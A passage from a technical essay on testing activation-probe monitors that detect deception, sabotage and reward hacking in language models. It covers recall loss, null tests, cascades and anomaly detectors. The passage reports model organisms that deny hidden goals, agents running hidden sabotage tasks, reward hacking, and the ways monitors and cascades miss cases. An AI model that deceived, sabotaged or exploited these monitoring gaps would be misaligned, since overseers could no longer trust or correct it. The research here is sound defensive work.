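The next step is to run the frozen probe on every condition and report its AUROC, along with its recall and false-positive rate at the threshold the operator uses. Sadhu and colleagues found that their probe's direction transferred between datasets much better than its threshold did. When they fixed the threshold across domains, false-positive rates rose to 77–94%.

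Results for each condition matter because a probe can fail in one condition while its overall score stays high. In one check, Sadhu and colleagues removed test cases that cited the same rule as a training case. The overall AUROC hardly changed (0.962 versus 0.956), but in the fundamental rights domain it fell from 0.909 to 0.731.

Small test sets make these figures unreliable. If a probe flags 10 of 1,000 benign examples, its actual false-positive rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%. If it catches 30 of 40 bad cases, its actual recall could be between 59% and 87%.

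### Diagnosing a loss of recall

If recall has fallen in a new condition, the tester first resets the threshold using benign examples from that condition. If that does not help, the tester refits the probe on labelled activations from the condition and scores it on held-out examples. The results point to one of three explanations.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
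| AUROC held, recall lost | AUROC high | Translation | Reset the threshold |
| AUROC low | AUROC high | The readable direction changed | Refit, then test for shortcuts |
| AUROC low | AUROC low | No linear signal found at this layer | Try other layers, then nonlinear probes |

Three invented cases show how this works. All three use a deception probe at layer 20 with an AUROC of 0.98 in its training domain and a recall of 75% at a 1% false-positive rate. For each new condition, the tester has 400 deceptive and 2,000 honest replies and uses half of each for refitting and half for scoring.

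| Invented condition | Frozen AUROC | Recall at deployed threshold | Recall after reset | Refitted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated customer chats | 0.98 | 20% | 75% | 0.98 |
| A trading agent's reports | 0.76 | 9% | 9% | 0.96 |
| A newly fine-tuned model | 0.51 | 1% | 1% | 0.52 |

In the translated chats, every score has fallen by 1.5 standard deviations. The ranking is intact, so resetting the threshold repairs the monitor completely.

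Resetting the threshold doesn't improve detection on the trading reports, but a refitted probe separates the classes well and would catch 57% of the lies at a 1% false-positive rate. A linear signal is therefore present along a direction that the frozen probe captures poorly. The tester still needs the matched comparison described earlier, with the same wording and format in both classes, to tell rotation from a change of shortcut.

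Refitting the probe at layer 20 barely helps for the fine-tuned model. The tester tries eight layers, and the best reaches 0.54. When the tester repeats the whole search with randomly shuffled labels, 40 of 200 runs do at least as well, so 0.54 is not good evidence of a signal. A signal could still exist in a nonlinear form, or at a layer or token position the tester did not try.

Real results are often less clear. A condition may spread the scores out as well as shift them. AUROC then stays high, but resetting the threshold restores only part of the recall. Typing errors had this effect in David and colleagues' study. Recall can also fall for several reasons at once, so it helps to record how much each repair restores.

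### Controls for refitting

A refitted probe can fail simply because it had too few examples. Suppose the two classes are 3 standard deviations apart and the noise is equal in all D directions. With n examples per class, a difference-of-means probe has an expected separation on new examples of about

9 / √(9 + 2D/n).

The term 2D/n comes from errors in the estimated means, which add up across coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates and 20 examples per class, the separation is 0.44 and the AUROC is 0.62, although the best possible probe would reach 0.98. With 1,000 examples per class, the AUROC rises to 0.94.

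Real activations are usually more favourable, because most of their variance lies in far fewer directions. Checkervarty found that probes typically made half of their eventual gain in AUROC with 7 to 17 examples of the relevant kind. Half the gain may still leave recall well below what an operator needs. A simple check is to refit the probe on half the data. If AUROC is higher with the full set than with half, a low score does not yet indicate signal loss.

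Positive examples are usually scarcer than negative ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that adding many honest examples to ten or fewer dishonest ones raised AUROC on MASK by 0.055 on average. In their spam task, doubling the positives with examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real ones. Using generated examples to increase the positives tenfold made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to fit the generator's style.

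To measure how well the procedure scores when there is nothing to find, the tester shuffles the labels at random and repeats everything from fitting to scoring many times. *Excess Separability* (2026) shows why the probe must be refitted each time. In simulations with no real effect, a test that kept the fitted probe and only resampled the examples reported an effect in 3.0–8.7% of cases, while a test that refitted the probe on shuffled labels did so in 2.0–2.5%.

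A tester who searches several layers must also search them in the shuffled runs. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), a study of protein models, applies the same shuffle at every layer. It also shuffles labels only within each protein, so that every protein keeps its share of positive labels. A tester can likewise shuffle labels only within each source of questions. In the sandbagging set described earlier, the source alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946. Shuffling within sources preserves that shortcut, so the shuffled probes would also score highly, and the tester would see that the real probe's score is weak evidence that it detects sandbagging.

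### Text baselines and layer search

Even a probe that beats shuffled labels may only be detecting which words appear in the text. The tester should compare it with a simple text classifier on the same examples, such as one that counts words and gives rarer ones more weight. It is also useful to compare the probe with random directions put through the same layer search.

Sadhu and colleagues made both comparisons on cases from 20 regulatory domains. Their probe had a mean AUROC of 0.952, but random directions reached 0.714, well above the chance level of 0.5, once the search had picked the best layer for them. Picking the best layer can raise the score even if random directions average 0.5 at every layer. For example, if a random direction's AUROC varied around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently at each of 17 layers, the best layer would average 0.68. Overfitting alone cannot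 explain the result, because the search and the final test used different examples. When two kinds of text differ strongly, a random direction can pick up some of the difference.

The text baselines came even closer, with an AUROC of 0.896 for word counts and 0.914 for a direction fitted to separate positive from negative film reviews. Before the experiment, Sadhu and colleagues had decided that the probe should clearly beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 of the 20 domains. It did so in 11. An earlier calculation had given 13, which would have met the threshold, partly because a software filter had accidentally left out the film-review direction.

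On the eleven held-out datasets, word counts and the probe had the same mean AUROC of 0.728. But the probe scored 0.783 against 0.523 for word counts on the main regulatory dataset, and 0.549 against 0.865 on a set of legal questions. Two monitors with the same average can detect different things, so evaluators should also compare them on each condition.

A stronger test changes only the fact that should determine the answer. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule that each case was supposed to break and refitted the probe, its AUROC rose slightly, to 0.955. The probe had apparently learned to recognise scenarios that sound like violations.

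They then built cases in which neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the label. In one example, a rule lets banks make simplified checks on dormant personal accounts below $1,000 and institutional accounts below $5,000, while a second rule swaps the limits. The two scenarios describe a personal account and an institutional account, each containing $2,500. Each rule permits one scenario and forbids the other. The original probe scored 0.501 on 800 such cases. The best refitted probe, a nonlinear one on a larger model, reached 0.670. A language model that reasoned step by step reached 0.849 on a subset, so the task was solvable.

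### Null tests that fail silently

A comparison with random directions, often called a null test, can fail without any sign. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes several such failures. One affects the fairer baseline mentioned earlier, which draws random directions with the same covariance as the model's activations. A single coordinate accounted for 59% of the variance in the Qwen model tested and 32% in the Llama model, so most random directions pointed along that coordinate. The 95th percentile of the absolute cosine between the random directions was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama.

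Against that baseline, even two nearly parallel behaviour directions would look unrelated. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation largely fixes this, raising the effective number of dimensions from about 1 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama.

Rescaling was not enough to fix another failure, which Reblitz-Richardson found in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct at the last token before the model's reply. The test measured how much of a direction lay in a subspace built from judgements about morality. Directions known to concern morality scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the random baseline of 0.557, so a low score at that token could not show that a direction was unrelated to morality.

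A report of a missing signal should include a positive control, a property that the test ought to detect. For example, a tester who refits a deception probe and finds no signal might use the same number of examples to fit a probe for another property that the model is known to represent. If that probe also fails, the fault may lie in the recordings or the fitting. If it succeeds, this shows that the method can work, though deception may still be harder to detect than the control property.

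*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that shuffled labels and random directions test different things. A shuffled-label test shows what the fitting procedure produces without real labels, while a random direction with matched covariance shows what a typical direction in the activations can do. A probe can pass one test and fail the other, so it is best to run both.

### Differences caused by the hardware

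Before attributing a small change to the new condition, the tester should check whether the model ran with the same settings. Rounding depends on how many requests the server processes together and the format in which it stores numbers. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on sentiment and spam probes in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Changing these settings altered only 0.076% of individual verdicts for activations at the end of the prompt. During generation, it altered 2.8%, mainly because rounding sometimes changed which token the model wrote, and later tokens then differed too. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where two runs had reached different tokens, but in at most 0.15% where the tokens matched. In 32-bit precision, changing only the number of requests altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

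Verdicts flipped in both directions, so overall accuracy understated the number of changes by a factor of two to nine. Khatri recommends reporting how many verdicts change, along with the server settings. A tester comparing a frozen probe with a refitted one can avoid most of this noise by scoring both on the same saved activations.

### Steering with a direction and removing it

Detection tests do not show whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads. Steering, which some of the studies above used to investigate this, turns an activation h into h + c·u, where u is a direction of length 1 and c sets the strength of the push. If the behaviour becomes more common as c increases, pushing along u is sufficient to affect it. Removal deletes the component along u:

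h′ = h − (h·u)u.

A necessity check deletes the component along u and measures whether the behaviour becomes less common, as it should if the behaviour depends on the information along u.

A steering effect means little unless unrelated directions have less effect. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a direction meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B against 320 random directions, all scaled to disturb the model's predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount. The real direction had a larger average effect than any of the random ones.

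Luo and colleagues also built 320 directions from the original pairs of examples, randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as positive. Four of these had a larger effect than the real direction, so the real direction's effect did not reach the significance level chosen in advance. But all four had a cosine above 0.8 with the real direction, as did a quarter of the 320 at a threshold of 0.5. If most pairs differ along the same line, random swaps often reproduce that line, with either sign, so the control was partly comparing the real direction with itself. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these cosines, which would also help in shuffled-label tests of difference-of-means probes.

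Removing the probe direction can also give a misleading result. In the earlier example with flat denials, the difference between class means was (2, 6), with deception as the first coordinate and denial as the second. Removing that direction leaves 95% of the length of the deception vector (2, 0), so the model could continue to lie much as before. The necessity check would then fail because of a problem with the probe direction, even if the model does use deception.

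Jiang (2026) objects more generally, in *Refit the Probe*, that a model may store the same value y in two coordinates, as (y, y). If a probe reads only the first, removing that coordinate makes the probe useless but leaves y intact in the second. The effect on behaviour then depends on which copy the model uses.

Jiang found this kind of redundancy in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After Jiang removed one direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang then kept fitting probes and removing their directions, usually until no linear probe worked or 100 directions had been removed. On two of the three tasks, the networks had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance when a single direction was removed. They lost 78–98% when the whole set was removed, in nine of the ten combinations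 of network and task, and at most 4% when random sets of the same size were removed.

A necessity check should therefore include a probe refitted after the removal and a comparison with random subspaces of equal size. Even then, a nonlinear copy of the information may survive. In one of Jiang's runs, the network still solved the task even though the information was no longer linearly readable at the tested layer.

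Evidence that a model uses a probe's direction causally is helpful for monitoring but not essential. A direction that is only a by-product of lying can still reveal lies, as long as the two keep occurring together. Causal use gives some reason to expect that they will, especially if the model can't easily get the same result another way. This evidence doesn't replace measuring recall, because a model may need a direction for a task and still lie without its activations moving far enough along that direction to trigger an alert.

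### How much a clean test proves

Even a perfect result leaves room for misses. If a probe misses a share p of bad cases, the chance that it catches n independent cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 detections without a miss, the miss rate could still be 1%, and after only 30 it could be nearly 10%. One miss in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% in each of the 36 combinations above would take about 10,800 bad cases, 300 for each, all of them caught.

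The cases must also be independent. If a tester makes 300 lies by changing the names in ten templates, the effective sample size may be closer to 10 than to 300. Reusing the test set to choose a layer or threshold also invalidates the bound. Sadhu and colleagues avoided this by dividing their data into four parts, one each for fitting the direction, choosing the layer, setting the threshold and running the final test.

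The bound applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. An experiment by Reblitz-Richardson illustrates this, though it did not test a probe. Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that excused a harmful request into the model GPT-OSS-20B, to see whether the model would stop refusing. It still refused in all seven cases. The 3/n rule, which is rough for small n, gives an upper bound of 43% on the success rate of these excuses (the exact calculation gives 35%). In a later version with stronger excuses, which this bound did not cover, the model complied in 6 of 10 cases.

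Detecting 300 lies in customer chats gives no statistical bound on the share of lies a probe would miss in trading reports, and testing more chats would not provide one. An operator who applies the result to trading reports is assuming that they are similar enough to the chats. The same problem arises when an attacker looks for cases that the probe misses, because those cases come from a different distribution than the one the tester sampled.

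### Flagging unusual activations

One way to watch for untested conditions is to raise an alert when activations look unlike those in the test data, whatever the probe's score. A common measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

M² = (x − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ),

where μ is the mean of ordinary activations and S their covariance. It adds up how far x lies from the mean in every direction, measured in standard deviations. A shift at right angles to the probe direction leaves the probe's score unchanged but can increase M².

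Because M² covers every direction, it is insensitive to small changes in any one of them. For normally distributed activations with 4,096 coordinates, M² averages 4,096 and has a standard deviation of about 91. A shift of 3 standard deviations along one direction adds only 9. A linear probe that reads that direction would have an AUROC of 0.98, compared with about 0.53 for M². A shift of 20 standard deviations adds 400 and is easy to detect. M² may therefore miss a behaviour that moves activations only slightly in a new direction.

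Tests on real models show similarly uneven results. EleutherAI trained Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to follow a flawed rule when it contained others. The detectors learned only from correct answers to easy questions, then had to detect use of the flawed rule on hard ones. The detector based on Mahalanobis distance had a mean AUROC of 0.87. It scored at least 0.988 on most datasets but poorly on three.

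*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), a later version of this work, found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. On tasks other than arithmetic, mean scores for Llama 3.1 8B were all below 0.8, and many were near chance. Different detectors tended to fail on the same datasets, so running several adds less protection than it would if they failed independently.

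Feng and colleagues tested whether such detectors help with their seven held-out types of failure. Their main monitors, language models trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, caught 39% of the failures on average. Adding Mahalanobis distance and a measure of how unlikely the text was under a language model raised this to 45%, a larger gain than they got from using a classifier with 20 times as many parameters.

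Unusual activations are also often harmless. Feng and colleagues set their alert threshold using familiar safe conversations, so the headline recall does not account for false alarms on unfamiliar safe ones. To measure those false alarms separately, they included 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili. Developers can add such examples to the training data once they have recognised them as harmless, but a service with constantly changing users will keep producing new ones.

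These detectors are probably most useful for finding conditions that the operator forgot to list. Reviewers can label a sample of the flagged conversations, and the operator can then test the probe on any new condition they find. A low alert rate is much weaker evidence of coverage than such a test, because a model can misbehave while its activations look ordinary. Reviewers also need to check a random sample of the conversations that neither the probe nor the detector flagged.

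## Training and combining monitors to cover more conditions

When tests show that a probe misses a behaviour under some condition, its operator can broaden the probe's training or run another monitor beside it. Some of the repairs described earlier each address one kind of change: component selection for a new domain, trajectory models for misleading framing, and label-free realignment for an updated model. Training on many more kinds of cases is a more general remedy because fewer conditions are then new to the probe.

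### A broad dataset of falsehoods

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) took this approach further than any earlier work, and its results are the strongest evidence that probes can generalise. The researchers, at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, built FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts. Half of the transcripts end in an honest reply, and the other half end in a reply that contradicts a well-known fact or something established earlier in the conversation, such as a tool's output.

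About three quarters of the dataset's transcripts take an existing conversation and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by "Yes" or "No". A "No" is a lie after an honest answer and an admission after a false one. The dataset contains all four combinations, so neither the word "No" nor the falsehood of the first answer is enough to predict the label. In most of the other transcripts, models play deception games, face pressure to lie or continue in a disreputable role. The dataset also controls for transcript length and number of messages, and an estimated 0.74% of its labels are wrong.

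They trained four kinds of probe on the dataset, each reading six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. The parameter counts below are for Qwen3.5-397B, a large openly available model.

| Probe | How it works | Parameters | AUROC on held-out FIBS examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | Averages six linear probes on one token | 24,582 | 0.925 |
| MLP ensemble | Averages six small neural networks on one token | 6.3 million | 0.956 |
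| EFC | Uses the mean and covariance of activations over many tokens | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
| Axial | A small transformer that attends across tokens, then across layers | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

(The figures for the two ensembles are averages over the separate layers, before the probes' scores are combined.)

The more important test used long tasks unlike anything in the dataset. In SHADE-Arena and BashArena, an agent with tools works on an ordinary task, and in some episodes it is also told to carry out a hidden side task. After each tool call, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They score the activations once with "No." as the reply and once with "Yes.", and use the difference. Any shift that affects both scores equally cancels out, so this method protects against one form of translation.

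The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a 1% false-positive rate. On Qwen3.5-397B, the EFC probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large open model.

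The probes had one advantage in this comparison: the agent's activations can reflect its instructions, including the side task, while the text monitors were not given the agent's system prompt or reasoning. A probe that only detected those instructions would also flag the steps before the side task began, which count as negatives, so this advantage cannot fully explain the probes' results. But if an agent turned to sabotage without instructions, its activations would not contain this signal. Several commercial monitors also refused many of the requests, so the researchers could not compare the probes with those models at their best.

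Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the test episodes, at the score that 1% of the negative steps exceeded. The recall figures therefore measure how well the scores separate the classes, but not whether an operator could have chosen the threshold in advance. They also used a more specific question in BashArena because its long episodes otherwise produced false positives, which they name as a possible obstacle to real deployments. Even with a false-positive rate of 1% per step, an honest episode of 50 steps would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

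For most of the larger models, the four designs were within 0.05 AUROC of one another in SHADE-Arena. With broad training data, even linear probes can therefore generalise well to an unfamiliar domain. Kimi K3 was an exception: the axial and EFC probes scored 0.98, while the linear ensemble scored 0.89. All the designs did much worse on the smallest model in each family.

Accuracy was still rising at the full 153,000 training examples. The smaller training sets sampled equally from the same 28 families of transcripts, so this trend shows the value of more examples from each family, not of adding new families. The results are good evidence about new domains, but the researchers trained new probes for each model, so there is little evidence about whether a frozen probe still works after a model update.

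### Lies that leave no trace in the text

FIBS contains lies that a careful reader of the transcript could identify. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on lies that depend on what a particular model believes. They asked each of eight model organisms whether it had a specific hidden goal. A denial was a lie if the organism had the goal and honest otherwise. Seven of the organisms came from Cooney and colleagues, who had concluded from their own tests that lie detectors could not yet support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

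The axial probes had AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that make assumptions about gender, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms in maths. Neither of the two earlier deception probes averaged an AUROC above 0.75 across Cooney and colleagues' 13 organisms. The studies differ in training data, probe design and test transcripts, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

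In the strictest comparison, two organisms gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other. With the written reasoning removed, their text was indistinguishable. The axial probe had an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials. Fine-tuned models often differ along many directions, so a single comparison between two models could look this good by chance. But on all eight organisms the probes ranked lies above honest denials more often than not, which would have only a 1 in 256 chance of happening if the direction of each difference were random.

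However, detecting the signal may not require a probe. The researchers also asked the organism whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe.

The researchers argue that the maths organism may not believe it has the hidden goal when nothing reminds it of the goal. AUROC rose to 0.93 after they placed an example of its behaviour earlier in the conversation. That fits their explanation, but the organism's denial of the goal then contradicts evidence in the conversation, which is the kind of lie a probe learns to detect from FIBS.

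The model organism that the researchers trained themselves steers customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. For those users, the probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.997. When the system prompt described a free-tier user, the organism also denied the goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of these denials, the same as its false-positive rate. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when serving free-tier users. Either way, an auditor questioning the model as a free-tier user would not have uncovered its behaviour towards enterprise customers.

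Probes also did well at detecting false statements that models developed in China made about politically sensitive topics, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 for every model but the smallest. This is weaker evidence that the probes access hidden beliefs, because a language model had labelled the answers by reading them and the researchers discarded the doubtful ones. The remaining classes may therefore differ in tone or content, which a probe could use to separate them.

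### New agent tasks and reward hacking

Hollinsworth and colleagues list several gaps in FIBS. Only 5.5% of its transcripts contain written reasoning, most are artificial, and almost none came from the models the researchers probed. In November FAR.AI released *SynthDeception* (2026), a set of realistic agent scenarios from several domains. It provides training data for new probes and an unfamiliar test for the FIBS probes on models of different sizes. Because the whole set is synthetic, operators should still confirm good results on real transcripts. For instance, Checkervarty's probes transferred better between generated conversations than between ones built from existing datasets.

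Monitors need suitable training data even when the model is large. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used a lie detector while labelling training data to choose which answers expensive, trusted reviewers should check. Undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% as the models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. But the method was brittle when the detector's training data differed from the data used to fine-tune the model.

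Researchers have also applied probes to reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. Goodfire found a difference-of-means direction using simple synthetic code examples. It reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and detect hacks that language models reading the chain of thought miss. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

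To check what the direction represented, Goodfire looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage was about computers built to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image model that hid information to cheat. The direction therefore responds to more than the format of the code examples. But the model was only reading about cheating in these passages. A monitor must also avoid flagging an honest agent that discusses test design or fixes a broken grader. Goodfire's examples of reward hacking include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which a model can do without cheating. Matched runs in which the model recognises the test but solves the task honestly would show whether the probe distinguishes this behaviour from cheating.

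### Why larger probes need the right data

A more flexible probe cannot learn a behaviour direction that is missing from its training data. As with a linear probe, ordinary gradient descent never changes the first-layer weights of a small neural network along a direction at right angles to all the training activations. The weights along that direction keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if training penalises large weights.

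Training several probes on the same data does not solve this problem, because they all lack the same information. More capacity can help greatly when the data do contain the relevant directions. The earlier example had eight domains, each with its own behaviour direction and a separation of 6 standard deviations. The probe that summed these directions had an AUROC of 0.93, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate would be only 42%.

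Suppose the operator instead runs eight probes, one for each direction, and flags a case if any of them crosses its threshold. If the probes' noise is independent, each can flag about 0.125% of harmless cases while keeping the total at 1%. Each threshold is then 3.0 standard deviations above the harmless average, and the monitor catches 99.9% of bad cases in all eight domains. But in a ninth domain with another unrelated direction, both the eight probes and the summed probe would catch only about 1% of bad cases, the same rate at which they flag harmless ones.

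A nonlinear probe trained on all eight domains could learn a similar rule, but it too would need examples from the ninth domain or a feature that the ninth shares with the others. The good results with FIBS suggest that sabotage in the two agent environments shares features with the lies in the training data, but some future kinds of deception may not.

### Probes for very long prompts

More capacity can also help a probe find a small signal among many irrelevant tokens. Kramár and colleagues studied this problem using requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their long prompts surround the request with related code and average more than 900,000 tokens, so a 100-token request would be about 0.01% of the prompt.

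The researchers selected a design for further work that compromises between averaging the scores, which dilutes the signal from such a short request, and taking the highest score, which causes false alarms. It passes each activation through a small neural network, computes a weighted average of the scores within every window of ten tokens, and takes the highest average. An attention probe, by contrast, learns how to weight the tokens but averages over the whole prompt. The table compares several designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

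| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Automated red-teaming attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average score | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
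| Selected window design | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The red-teaming attacks are narratives that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to disguise harmful requests. The second linear probe seems to miss few attacks of any kind, but it also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

Better design solved the problem of prompt length more clearly than any other. The attention probe, trained on short prompts, missed 87.9% of long attacks. Adding long prompts to its training data reduced this to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected design did nearly as well without training on any long prompts. Suitable data was still necessary, but the short prompts already contained examples of harmful requests, so the probe mainly needed a better way to combine scores.

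The selected probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns, twice as many as the language model, even though the training data included some attacks of this kind. It also missed 42.5% of the red-teaming attacks, a type that was not in its training data. The researchers say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

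Small differences between the designs are unreliable. To rank the designs, Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into one figure that weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They trained each design from 100 random starting points, kept the version with the lowest validation error and estimated how often one design would beat another if they repeated this procedure. They estimated that the selected design would beat the linear probes every time, but would beat a design found by an automated search only 51% of the time.

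These comparisons measure variation between training runs, but the limited number of test cases also adds uncertainty. For example, the false-positive rates on harmless conversations about security are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test used 61 conversations. The selected probe's rate of 11.5% would then mean 7 false alarms, which is consistent with a true rate of about 6% to 22%.

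### Running two monitors side by side

A language-model monitor can catch some behaviour that a probe misses. If a model update changes the direction that represents a behaviour, a frozen probe may stop detecting it, but a separate model that reads the output is not directly affected. A probe may also detect a false denial that looks just like an honest one in the text. The benefit of using both depends on how often they miss the same cases.

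Suppose each monitor misses 20 of 100 bad cases, and an alert from either is enough. If the misses are independent, the second monitor also misses a fifth of the first one's 20, so the pair misses 4 cases. If both monitors miss the same 20 cases, the second adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ·m(1 − m),

where m is each monitor's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the pair misses 12%. False alarms also add up. Two monitors with 1% each can produce up to 2% together.

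This range is wide in the Gemini study's red-teaming results, where the selected probe missed 42.5% of the attacks and the language model missed 20.7%. The two monitors run side by side would miss 8.8% if their errors were independent, but 20.7% if the probe also missed every attack that the language model missed. Attacks that disguise a request well could easily evade both. An operator therefore has to run both monitors on the same labelled cases and count the shared misses to find the combined miss rate.

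### Cascades and the cases they never check

Running a language model on every exchange is expensive, so developers often use a cascade, in which a probe screens all traffic and a language model checks only some of it. Although independent errors help when two monitors run side by side, they make this kind of cascade miss more bad cases. Suppose the probe clears 20 of 100 bad cases and sends the other 80 to the language model, which makes the final decision. If the language model independently misses a fifth of those 80, it misses 16, and the cascade misses 36 in total. If the two monitors' errors coincide completely, the probe has already cleared every case the language model would have missed, and the total is 20.

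Kramár and colleagues use a better arrangement with two thresholds. The cascade clears cases that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one and sends only the cases in between to the language model. For example, the probe might clear 5 of 100 bad cases, flag 40 and pass on 55. If the language model misses a fifth of those 55, it adds 11 misses, so the cascade misses 16 in total, compared with the 20 that either monitor would miss alone.

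In one study, a cascade that sent 8% of cases from a probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower estimated error than either the probe or the language model alone. Combining a probe with Flash could beat Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. But most of the error bars overlap, so the savings are much more certain than the gain in accuracy. Sending too many cases to the language model eventually increased the error, because the model overruled some of the probe's correct decisions.

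A cascade works well only while bad cases score high enough to reach the second stage. Suppose a behaviour moves to directions that the probe does not read, so that bad cases get the same scores as ordinary traffic. If the cascade sends 8% of traffic to the second stage and flags a further 1% outright, it clears 91% of the bad cases without a second check. Even a perfect language model at the second stage would miss these cases, because it never receives them. The logs could still show 99% accuracy for that stage, since the figure covers only the cases that reached it.

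The operator can reduce this risk by sending the language model a random sample of the cases the probe clears. A 2% sample would seldom include an isolated harmful request. But if someone made 100 harmful requests that the probe cleared, there would be an 87% chance that at least one reached the language model. The operator can also use the sample to check whether the probe has begun to miss a new kind of case, and add any such cases to the probe's training data.

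### Describing activations in words

Probes have fixed labels, so they cannot report a behaviour that nobody trained them on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that needs no such labels. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first writes a short description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone.

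If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average value of

|h − R(z)|².

The second model learns by ordinary regression, while the first learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction. This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To encourage readable text, the researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalise large departures from that starting point. The finished autoencoders reconstruct 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

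During safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions sometimes indicated that the model suspected it was being tested without saying so. Such a suspicion cannot be verified directly, but it appeared in the descriptions less often when the researchers made the scenarios more realistic. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Automated auditors were also better at finding the cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour when they used the descriptions.

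The descriptions can include false details. For example, a description of a passage about a dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right and that claims repeated over neighbouring tokens were more reliable, but they still checked their findings by other methods. In one check, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme, then steered the model using the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

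A description that reconstructs an activation well can also leave out a behaviour that a probe would detect. For example, if two equally common classes have means 3 standard deviations apart in a space with 4,096 coordinates and equal noise in each, a linear probe could reach an AUROC of 0.98. But the difference between the classes accounts for only about 0.05% of the total variance, so a description that omitted it would lose almost no reward. Real activations are less uniform, so this share could be higher or lower. A description that doesn't mention deception is therefore not evidence that there is none. Writing a paragraph for each activation also takes far more compute than running a probe, which makes the method better suited to audits than to monitoring all traffic.

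An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations that researchers insert into its own layers. It lets an auditor ask more specific questions, such as what word a model is hiding, without first training a classifier for that word. Hollinsworth and colleagues used oracles to help investigate the maths organism whose denials their probe had missed.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that oracles can develop blind spots of their own. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", while giving clues to it. They then trained an oracle on activations from each model and compared it with an oracle trained on the original model. The table gives results for models that were trained only on the hiding task and would give clues.

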